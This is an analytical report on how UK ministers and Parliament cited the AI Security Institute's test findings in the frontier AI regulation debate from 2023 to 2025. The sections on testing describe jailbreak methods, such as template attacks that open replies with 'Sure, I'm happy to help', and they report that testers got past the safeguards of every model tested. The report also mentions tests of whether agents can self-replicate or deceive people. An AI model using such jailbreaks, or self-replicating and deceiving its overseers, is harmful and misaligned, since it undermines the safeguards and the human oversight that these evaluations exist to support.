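# How UK ministers and Parliament have used the AI Security Institute's findings in policy debate

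## The institute, the promised bill and three uses of evidence

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the UK government that tests the most capable AI models, where possible before their developers release them. Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It has no legal powers over the companies, so it relies on their cooperation to test their models. It shares its findings with the developers and ministers, and makes some of them public.

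Since then ministers, MPs and peers have quoted the institute's findings, or pointed to its existence, in arguments over whether Britain needs a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. In 2024 the Labour government promised a frontier AI bill that would place duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced one by early December 2026. It is an open question whether the institute's findings have strengthened the case for that bill, taken its place, or mainly helped to advertise Britain.

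### What the institute tests

In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, ministers gave the new body the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It was to test models, do its own research, and share information among companies, governments and the public. The department reasoned that governments cannot make good policy on a technology they do not understand. Most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those related to weapons, also need secret knowledge that only a state holds.

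Early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) set out what it would look for. On cyber attacks, and on chemistry and biology, its testers ask whether a model makes it meaningfully easier for someone to do harm on a large scale. On autonomy, they ask whether a model can copy itself, deceive people or build a more capable model when it works as an AI agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools and little human involvement. They also test the safeguards that developers add to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, by looking for inputs that get past them, called jailbreaks. Their tests also cover effects on society, such as persuasion.

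The techniques differ in how much work they require. The easiest is to ask the model a bank of questions and have a second AI model grade the answers against rubrics that human experts wrote. To test agents, staff often hide a "flag" in a target computer system and see whether the model can find it. Red-teamers, who are specialists in the relevant field, spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. The most demanding method is the human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in one tier triggers the next. A light automated round takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, and the deepest kind can take several weeks. The paper describes this tiered approach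 as an ideal that staff were still working towards.

The same staff acknowledged a limit that is important when politicians cite test results. A test shows what the testers got a model to do in the time they had. Someone with more time, better prompts or better tools might get it to do more, and the staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out everything a model can do. The institute also does not certify anything as safe. Anyone who concludes from a failed test that a model cannot do the task is therefore claiming more than the evidence shows.

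The AI Security Institute is well funded by government standards. In 2026 it reported a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Beaumont (2025), then its director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

### Access by consent

All of this depends on voluntary access, as developers have no legal duty to agree to testing. The leading companies agreed at Bletchley Park to work with governments on testing their next models. Firmer arrangements followed with individual firms. Beaumont mentions memorandums between the UK government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each with a commitment to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The institute lacks the capacity to test every release. In 2024 it chose models by estimating how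 likely they were to have harmful capabilities, taking the computing power used in training as a rough guide, along with how widely available the model would be.

The kind of access a developer gives the institute matters nearly as much as whether it gives any. A developer could give staff a few days with the finished product and still truthfully say that the institute had tested it. To test a model well, staff want both the version the public will get and one without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. They also want to switch the safeguards on and off, train the model further themselves, and talk to the engineers who know it best. They need enough time to report back before the model is released.

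The institute cannot demand access to a model, order a developer to fix a fault, or stop or delay a release. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote at the outset that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for any release decision. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute described itself as "a secondary check". Developers do act on what it tells them, and Beaumont writes that joint work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks turned up dozens of vulnerabilities, including new jailbreaks that work across many requests. But developers decide whether to act, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could change that.

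Members of both Houses have asked ministers about giving the institute statutory or regulatory powers. In March 2025 one MP asked about the merits of giving it regulatory powers, and Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answering as a science minister, restated the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. In July another MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. When "binding regulatory functions" came up in the Lords that October, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, praised the institute's research and then, like Clark, referred to the existing regulators.

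Consent can also fail for reasons outside both the institute and the developer. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The Trump administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Ministers had no law to invoke during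 that time, only diplomacy. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they announced that testing of the latest models was under way after "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

### Its place in government

For most of its life the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Sunak had created in 2023. In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, to stress risks with security implications. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, broke up the department in July 2026. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

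The move put the institute closer to the prime minister, though it is harder to judge whether it also gave the institute more influence. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained a seat at the cabinet table. But in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop called the break-up of DSIT a mistake. Dunlop objected that Narayan's responsibilities were now split between two departments, when he could have had one united department behind him.

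### What the public sees, and what it does not

In 2024 the institute said it would publish "a select portion" of its results and withhold material that is commercially confidential, sensitive or relevant to national security. It also keeps the details of its methods private, because a developer who knew them could prepare a model for the test.

Developers hear the institute's results before they release a model. Officials in national security and across government receive briefings and take part in exercises to prepare for capabilities that models do not yet have. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet published with the institute's first public overview of its findings, says that results feed into "day-to-day engagement" with companies, security partners and other governments. The overview came out two years after the institute was founded. Advice to the prime minister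 can also reach the public. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* on its website.

So when a minister and a backbencher argue about the institute's findings, the minister may have read things that the backbencher cannot. Even a parliamentary committee can struggle to get a meeting. On 7 September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and that nobody had confirmed the request until that week.

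### How findings enter Parliament

A finding can reach Parliament by several routes, and they differ in how hard anyone can press the person who cites it.

Speeches give ministers the most freedom. Other members can interrupt or reply in a Commons or Lords debate, but ministers also make policy speeches outside Parliament. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" at Imperial College London, where MPs could not intervene to ask when legislation would be necessary.

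Kyle (2025) announced the change of name to the Commons in *AI Security Institute*, a written ministerial statement, which is a formal announcement that goes into Parliament's published record without a debate. A colleague repeated it in the Lords on the same day.

Ministers have less freedom when they answer questions. With a written question, the member chooses the subject and the minister replies in writing some days later, so an answer that misses the point goes unchallenged until somebody asks again. Members can follow up immediately on an oral question. Westminster Brief records an exchange in May 2026 in which an MP asked what the government was doing to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly. Narayan listed the institute first, describing it as "deep capability in Government", and the MP immediately responded by citing scientists' warnings that advanced AI could threaten human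 existence.

The closest questioning comes from select committees, cross-party groups of MPs or peers that examine a policy and publish reports on it. On 13 December 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, and her most senior official. Its transcript, *Oral evidence* (2023), contains 67 numbered questions. Committees can also produce findings about the institute itself. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the same committee reported in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and it called on the next government to name any that had refused. By convention the government replies to a committee's report in writing, normally within two months, and responds to each recommendation in turn, so ministers can reject a recommendation but can hardly ignore it.

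### What it means to use a finding

In 1979 Carol Weiss, an American scholar who had long studied how her government handled social science, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research. One is close to the ordinary sense of acting on evidence: officials face a problem, research supplies the missing knowledge, and they decide accordingly. Weiss thought this rare. According to AcaWiki's summary of her paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, it takes an "extraordinary concatenation of circumstances": people with the authority to make a well-defined decision, a decision that depends at least partly on information, and findings that are clear, timely and not in conflict with strong political interests.

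Other meanings on Weiss's list fit Westminster better. In one, people who have already taken sides use research as ammunition. It seldom changes anyone's mind, but it helps those who already agree with it. Weiss did not consider this improper, but she thought fairness required that all sides be able to see the research, and not all sides can see the institute's unpublished results.

She also described tactical use, in which the content of the research hardly matters. An agency under pressure to act can reply that it is studying the problem, which deflects criticism and delays the decision. Or it can ally itself with well-known researchers to share their prestige.

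The political scientist Christina Boswell developed this last idea in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. She distinguished two ways in which expert knowledge lends authority. It can legitimise an organisation, because a ministry with a respected research unit looks competent more or less whatever the unit finds. It can also substantiate a position, when officials cite a study to make a policy they have already chosen look sounder. The distinction is useful here because a minister who cites AISI may be relying on a particular test result or only on the fact that Britain has such an institute.

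From these accounts one can draw three uses that suit the argument over a frontier AI law.

In a *justifying use*, a speaker cites a finding as a reason for a particular law or decision, whether or not the finding changed the speaker's mind. An MP who has wanted a law for years and quotes a new test result to support it is making a justifying use, even if Weiss would have classed it as ammunition.

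A *substitute use* cites the institute or its testing as a reason why a law is not needed, or not yet needed. In April 2026 an MP asked about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the institute had tested over 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment". He did not explicitly say that this made a requirement unnecessary, but he answered a question about compulsory assessment by describing voluntary testing. Such answers are not always evasions. If voluntary testing does get faults fixed, a law might add cost and little safety. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether all the important developers take part, whether they fix the faults that testers find, and what happens when a developer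 refuses.

A *branding use* cites the institute to show British leadership and draws no policy conclusion from any result. "World-leading" is often the giveaway.

The founding paper allowed for all of these uses. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute's work would inform regulation. It called a better understanding of the risks "the first step" and said the regulatory framework would follow, but set no date for reaching a sufficient understanding. It also described the institute as the first state-backed body of its kind and said it would make Britain a global hub for safety research.

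These categories cover only what people say in public, so they miss some of the influence that evidence has. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015), which draws partly on Weiss, has a separate category, conceptual use, for research that changes how policymakers think about a problem without settling any one decision. A minister who leaves a private briefing more worried, and never mentions it, has used the institute's evidence in that sense, but a search of the parliamentary record will not show it.

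### Five questions for each case

We can compare the episodes by asking, for each one, what the institute found, who cited the finding, how accurately they cited it, what conclusion they drew and what decision followed.

In an invented example of the three uses, a backbencher who wants the frontier AI bill asks about it in the Commons, and the minister replies, "Thanks to our world-leading AI Security Institute, we know that today's models cannot carry out a serious cyber attack on their own, so this is not the moment to rush into legislation."

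Suppose the finding behind this was as follows. The testers gave two models twenty attempts each, with a time limit, to break into a simulated company network. Neither model took it over. The better one completed six of the nine steps on its best attempt, and the testers wrote that more time might have changed the outcome.

The person citing the report is a minister, whose government decides whether to introduce the bill. She may have read an unpublished annex that the backbencher has not.

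Her accuracy is poor, though a listener could easily miss the errors. She refers to two models as "today's models" and describes a failure within a time limit as "cannot". She also omits the six completed steps and the testers' warning. Each change makes the result sound more reassuring than it was.

She concludes that legislation should wait, which makes this a substitute use. "World-leading" adds some branding, but the label depends on the conclusion. If she had stopped before the word "so", only the branding would remain. The backbencher could respond by quoting the six steps out of nine and arguing that Parliament should act before a model completes all of them, which would be a justifying use of the same test.

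The last question is the hardest to answer. If a year passes without a bill, it might have stalled even without the test result, because parliamentary time was short or because the companies or Washington objected. Attributing the delay to the finding would require evidence that something changed after it arrived, such as a draft being withdrawn or a minister reversing a position she had argued for a month before. Without that evidence, the record shows only that the minister gave the test as her reason for waiting and that the government waited.

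## The first test results and the case against early regulation, 2023–24

In the speech announcing the institute, Rishi Sunak presented it as Britain's alternative to early legislation. It was therefore part of the argument against an early law before it had published any results.

### Understand first, legislate later

Sunak's view of AI safety testing could easily have led to a law. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told his audience at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023 that only the companies building advanced AI were testing it for safety. He said that even they did not always understand what their models might become able to do, that competition gave them an incentive to hurry, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

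Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate". His government believed in innovation and would always presume in its favour, and he questioned how anyone could write sensible laws "for something we don't yet fully understand". The state would learn to test the models itself. It had already invested £100 million in a taskforce, which now became the institute, and Sunak said the companies had trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models".

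Testing can reduce ignorance about AI, but it can't settle whether government should favour innovation by default. A minister who thought too little was known about AI to regulate it, and who also favoured innovation by default, could accept every result the institute produced and still decline to legislate.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak had overstated how poorly AI is understood. In comments the University of Oxford (2023) published in response to the speech, he called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" and said it ignored an "incredible range of research".

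In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had already called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. The committee's later report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), records the government's replies. In November the government wrote that "rather than rushing to legislate" it wanted to learn about the models while it considered how to act. In December Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, told the committee that "every Government will have to legislate eventually", but that there would be no AI bill before the general election because it would take too long to become law.

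Ministers made the case against early regulation most fully in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 6 February 2024 in reply to a consultation on the previous year's white paper. The white paper had left AI to existing regulators, guided by five broad principles. Ministers now conceded that this might not work for the most capable general-purpose models. Such models do not fit within any one regulator's remit, and existing rules tend to fall on the organisations that use a model, which may be unable to fix its developer's mistakes.

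Ministers therefore expected every country to need binding rules eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured". Britain's would apply only to the few developers of the most powerful systems. Ministers suggested identifying these systems by both the computing power used to train them and tests of what they can do.

The institute's job was to supply the understanding. Ministers called its work "fundamental to informing the UK's regulatory framework" and expected better testing to act as an early warning system for some of the worst risks. If the testers found a dangerous capability, they would take it up with the developer and with the parts of government that manage AI risks. As for a law, ministers wrote that they would consider one only if they concluded that:

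- existing measures against the risks were no longer adequate, and a targeted rule would reduce them;
- they could not count on all the relevant parties to carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- a law would reduce the risks significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

None of these conditions included a test result. Ministers did not say what a model would have to do, or which safeguards would have to fail, before they would call existing measures inadequate. When to intervene was one of the questions they said they would discuss with experts over the coming months. So the institute was to gather evidence for a decision, but nobody had settled what kind of evidence would be enough.

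Still, ministers made a reasonable case for caution, arguing that early rules could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle useful work. They also acknowledged that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary arrangements would become much harder to govern if more firms built highly capable models.

But a lack of knowledge is a stronger argument against some laws than others. A rule about how developers must build their models requires much more knowledge of the models than a duty to let the government test them or to report the company's own test results. Such a duty would also have helped to supply the knowledge that Sunak said was missing. Ministers themselves noted in the reply that the United States was beginning to explore mandatory reporting for the most powerful systems.

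### The tests of May 2024

The AI Security Institute published its first results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, on 20 May 2024, just before an international AI summit in Seoul. The paper covers five large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. All five were already in public use, so this was not the pre-deployment testing that companies had agreed to at Bletchley Park. The institute identified the models only by colour and gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

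The results on jailbreaks were the most worrying. The four models for which the institute reported figures mostly refused harmful questions when testers asked them outright, although one complied with as many as 28% of the questions in a private set. The testers then used simple attacks, such as inserting the question into a prepared template. A well-known attack of this kind tells the model to start its reply with "Sure, I'm happy to help". When testers made five attempts at each question, all four models complied at least once with almost every question.

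An attack might also have made the models' answers less accurate, and so less dangerous. To check, the testers used the same attacks with harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy, so the harmful answers may have been correct too.

The models looked much weaker on cyber attacks. The testers gave them 83 public hidden-flag challenges written for high-school students and 12 for university students, plus ten private challenges whose solutions no model could have seen in training. With three attempts at each challenge, the best models solved more than half of the school-level set. On the university-level set, they sometimes worked out how a file had been built but made no progress on any other type of problem.

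In chemistry and biology, the testers asked the models more than 600 private questions and compared the answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most models did about as well as the experts. The institute described this as knowledge at the level of "humans with PhD-level training", and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) repeated the phrase.

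The comparison involved few experts, though. In three of the four subject areas, only two or three experts answered each question, and in the fourth, eleven experts divided the questions among themselves. The test also measured only knowledge, not whether a model would help an amateur make something dangerous. The institute was starting to examine that in human uplift studies.

The testers also tried some of the models as agents, mainly on software tasks. Two models completed between 20% and 40% of the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, and none of those that could take more than four hours. The institute generalised this in its summary to say that "no current models" could tackle the long tasks, although it reported attempts by only two.

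All these figures are now out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tests. This pace supports the worry that a detailed law would date quickly. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to wait until understanding has matured, because the models keep changing.

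In May 2024 a politician could have used the results to argue for or against early regulation, though the institute itself did neither. The models struggled with university exercises and could not finish a long task, which was a reason to think there was still time. The jailbreaks supported the case for regulation because they were relevant to the February condition, which concerned whether voluntary measures were working. They did not settle that question, since a company can keep its promises in good faith and still build safeguards that fail.

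On the same day, however, its chair took a position on regulation. The AI Security Institute had said that it would not determine government regulation, but in its *Fourth progress report* (2024), which also announced that basic jailbreaks worked, he repeated the government's case against regulating early. He listed the main beliefs behind the government's AI strategy, among them that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation".

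### What the committees relied on

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had reported in February, three months before the institute published any results. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), compared the likely effect of these models to the invention of the internet. According to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, the committee thought that catastrophic risks "cannot be ruled out" but found no "agreed warning indicators". It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models.

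The peers were mainly concerned with how the institute might go wrong. They recommended, among other things, guarding it against regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. Donelan (2024) replied to their recommendations in April, and in her covering letter she agreed with them about how much change the technology would bring.

The Commons science committee had only three days to use the test results, which the institute published on 20 May 2024. The committee agreed its report on 23 May, with a general election approaching. In the chapter on the institute, the MPs mention in half a sentence that it had released evaluations of five models, but they do not report what the evaluations showed. They credit the institute with a "decisive role in shaping the UK's regulatory approach to AI" without naming a finding that shaped it.

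The committee's main concern was the institute's access to models before release. In April Politico had reported that only Google DeepMind had given such access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so. The committee had not verified the report itself, and wrote that the companies' failure to give access would undermine the institute's mission "if true". It also noted that Donelan, when MPs questioned her in the Commons, had not confirmed which models the institute would test before release. The institute's chair wrote in its progress report that his staff had tested one frontier model before its release and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but he named neither the model nor the companies.

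The MPs asked the government to disclose which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether the developers had made changes or declined to. They also asked it to name any developers that had refused access and to give those developers' reasons.

The committee was cautious about legislation. It said the next government should "stand ready" to introduce a law if existing regulators, existing legislation and voluntary commitments proved insufficient, a position close to what ministers had said in February. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, told Computer Weekly that the government should legislate quickly if any regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. Testing AI models would not show whether regulators had those powers.

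The MPs went further than ministers in one respect. They asked the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, including which measures of a model's performance it would consider, and then to report to Parliament every quarter on whether the criteria had been met. This would have given the institute's results a definite role in the decision, and it was probably the report's most useful recommendation for anyone who wanted evidence to influence that decision.

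### A reply from a different government

Sunak lost the election in July 2024, so the new Labour government replied to the committee. Parliament published the reply on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the committee's report. Whittaker, who summarised it for the law firm Burges Salmon, counted responses to 62 recommendations. The government agreed that Britain needed a law specific to AI. It said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Labour had already promised such a law in 2024, so the committee deserves little credit for the commitment.

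Despite the request, ministers still did not say which companies had allowed testing and which had refused. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute access to their latest models before release. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested".

### The five questions

The institute's findings barely featured in the argument over a law in this period. They were mixed. The models tested had weak safeguards and broad scientific knowledge, but limited skill at cyber attacks and long tasks. Ministers often cited the institute but seldom its findings. Shortly after the tests, an MP asked what the government was doing to keep Britain at the forefront of safe AI research. The written answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, mentions among a list of achievements that the institute had "just published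 headline results". The answer used the results for branding, and it was accurate because it made no claim about what they showed.

Sunak's speech was a pure case of substitute use, because he offered the institute as the alternative to an early law when it had no findings that could have supported or embarrassed him. The Commons committee came closer to a justifying use, but it cited a news report about access rather than the institute's findings, and it concluded only that the next government should be ready to act. Later committees asked for access to be made a legal right.

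No bill followed before the election. The argument for understanding AI before regulating it was probably not the only reason, because Donelan had also told MPs that there was too little time to pass one. In April 2024, a month before the institute published its first test results, the Financial Times reported that officials were already starting to draft a law on AI.

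## The AI Opportunities Action Plan and the institute's change of name, 2025

Within days of winning the July 2024 election, Labour ministers asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley Park summit, for a plan to use AI to increase economic growth. On 10 January 2025 they told the Commons science committee that a consultation on binding rules would come soon, and three days later they published Clifford's plan. The institute had a part in both policies, and it was renamed by the middle of February.

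### The plan and the government's response

*AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) made 50 recommendations. Clifford wanted twenty times more public computing power by 2030, zones where data centres could get electricity and planning permission quickly, much wider use of AI in public services, and a government unit to back British companies at the frontier of AI. He thought Britain could hardly achieve the fastest growth in the G7 without embracing AI, and that investing too little was far riskier than investing too much. His first guiding principle was to "be on the side of innovators".

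Ministers introduced the plan by presenting AI safety as an existing British achievement. Peter Kyle, the science secretary, wrote in the foreword that Britain should now lead in seizing AI's opportunities, "as we have done on AI safety". The launch statement in the parliamentary record includes a similar claim: "We have led the world on AI safety."

The plan mentions the institute in four places. Clifford first listed it among Britain's strengths, as the source of the country's "global leadership on AI safety and governance", and in the same line praised Britain's "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach". In recommendation 20, on headhunting a few elite researchers from abroad, he cited the institute's success in hiring and suggested that some of the recruits might work there. In recommendation 29 he proposed expanding the institute's grants for safety research, as part of a wider effort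 to develop tools for checking AI systems.

In Recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to keep supporting the institute and to expand its research on testing models, on the foundations of safety and on society's resilience to AI. He noted that it was the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release, and called its success "a significant and growing source of international influence". He also wrote that ministers must quickly make clear how they would regulate frontier models, and that a top priority of any such regulation should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" the institute had built up.

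That last condition could support quite different laws, because Clifford did not say which risk he had in mind. Developers give the testers access voluntarily, and a badly designed law might lead them to cooperate only as far as it required. But the Commons committee had worried about companies that did not cooperate, and a legal right to test would protect the institute's work from that.

Ministers replied the same day in the UK government's response, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). They agreed with all three recommendations. They did not mention the institute in their answer on headhunting, and on grants they said they would try to find more money in later spending reviews. On recommendation 23, they promised to confirm the institute's funding and consult on legislation, and they went further than Clifford had asked: "The government intends to establish AISI as a statutory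 body." They gave spring 2025 as the date for these commitments.

A statutory body is one that Parliament creates or recognises in an Act. That status would have made the institute harder for a later government to close, but would not by itself have obliged developers to hand over their models. Ministers did not say which powers, if any, they meant to give it. They presented the proposed law partly as a growth policy that would provide "regulatory certainty to help kickstart growth" as well as protection from the critical risks of the next generation of models.

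Neither document cites a test result. Clifford comes closest when he says that the institute had tested models before release, but he doesn't say how the models performed. The May 2024 results had been public for almost eight months by then. They showed that testers had easily got past every model's safeguards, which was plainly relevant to a section on regulating frontier models, yet Clifford and the ministers could have written the same passages if the safeguards had held.

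Most of this is branding, but ministers also drew policy conclusions. They promised money, a consultation and a place in law on the strength of the institute's reputation. Boswell's account of how a respected research unit lends authority regardless of what it finds fits these passages well.

### The Paris declaration

On 10 and 11 February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, the successor to the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the closing declaration, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), but Britain and the United States did not. The signatories made general commitments to open, inclusive, ethical and safe AI, to wider access to it, and to making it sustainable "for people and the planet".

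According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the declaration but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated these reasons almost word for word in a written answer to a peer's question in the Lords. She added that the government still intended to legislate on AI, and that any law must fit "a broader global approach to AI security".

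The government's complaint about the declaration was partly justified. The signatories did not mention national security, and their short paragraph on trust and safety is mostly praise for the earlier summits. Still, an omission is a weak reason to reject a statement of principles that the government largely accepted. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what ministers disagreed with. The AI Security Institute studied the national security questions that the declaration left out, but the government's published explanations do not refer to its findings.

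Many people suspected that the American position had influenced Britain's refusal to sign. JD Vance, the US vice-president, had told the summit that too much regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. Downing Street denied any connection, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) quotes its spokesman as saying, "This isn't about the US." The day before, Kyle had called the United States an "unignorable force", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The prime minister's spokesperson then told reporters that the government was not aware of the American position, although the US objections were already public. The Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", since Britain wanted more about security and the Americans disliked regulation.

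### From Safety to Security

Three days after the summit closed, Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference. Unlike Clifford, he used its findings. Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, told his audience that:

- the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the past 18 months;
- in 2024 models had for the first time shown PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions;
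- developers' safeguards were "not currently sufficient", and the institute could get past those of every model it had tested;
- capabilities were almost certain to go on improving, and AI agents would bring new risks.

He was fairly careful with them. By specifying "question sets", he avoided suggesting that a model could do a scientist's job, and his claim about safeguards matches the figures the institute had published for four models. Showing a trend over 18 months requires repeated tests, so he must have relied on more than the May 2024 paper for that claim, but he did not say what else he used. The last item is a forecast.

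Kyle could have started to build a case for a law by saying publicly that developers' safeguards were not good enough, but he did not mention the frontier AI bill. He said that understanding the risks would help the government to work with companies, and assured the audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". He used the findings to justify the institute's new focus, which was a modest decision by his own account, because he said in the accompanying press release that the institute's work "won't change".

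Kyle did announce some changes. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory to assess models' scientific capabilities, looking for knowledge with both civilian and military uses. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers had released them openly. Earlier in the speech he had mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models had just surprised the industry. He said he could not discuss the results of this testing in public but would share them with Britain's allies, so MPs would know less about them than allied governments.

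The institute "will not focus on" bias or freedom of speech, according to *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government press release issued with the speech.

Kyle made his formal announcement to Parliament on 24 February. The UK government statement opens with the action plan and its promise of "a new era of prosperity and wealth creation", and continues, "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents." On this argument, security comes first because growth depends on people and businesses adopting AI, and they will not adopt a technology they cannot trust. Kyle added that the new name better reflected the priorities the institute's staff had "always focussed on", and that other teams in his department dealt with bias.

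The statement includes none of the test findings from Kyle's Munich speech. Kyle kept the general warning that models might become a danger if people stopped directing them, which he took from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. On the same day, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. He mentioned the 18-month rise in capabilities but not that every model's safeguards had failed. Any MP could read the Munich speech online, but the documents he addressed to Parliament included less of the institute's evidence than the speech did.

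### How to read the change

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had been on security from the start. The institute's published record largely supports him, since none of its May 2024 tests measured bias. Kyle did not drop the more speculative dangers either. At Munich he named loss of control as a subject of the institute's research and said that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". Fortune (2025) nevertheless asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on AI getting out of control, an easy impression to get from the press release, which left that risk off its list.

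The claim that the institute had always had these priorities is harder to defend. When Sunak announced it in 2023, he said it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme. Birtwistle told LBC that ministers had earlier promised to tackle a range of harms through the institute, and that it was "unclear if there's still a plan" to deal with them elsewhere. Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government scheme that supports ways of reducing bias in AI systems. The scheme may be useful, but it does not replace testing of the leading models for bias by a state body before the public uses them.

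Critics saw the change as a political adjustment. Birtwistle linked it to Paris and said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The AI Now Institute went further in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), taking the work with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to using frontier AI in defence. Kyle had described that work as assessing what models can do, which does not amount to deploying them.

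Ministers had growth in mind and said so in the title of the press release. They also used the release to announce an agreement under which Anthropic would explore how its AI could improve public services. The government tests Anthropic's models and also wants the company's help with growth, which gives ministers some reason to avoid a dispute with it over safety, although nothing in the announcement suggests that the agreement affected any test.

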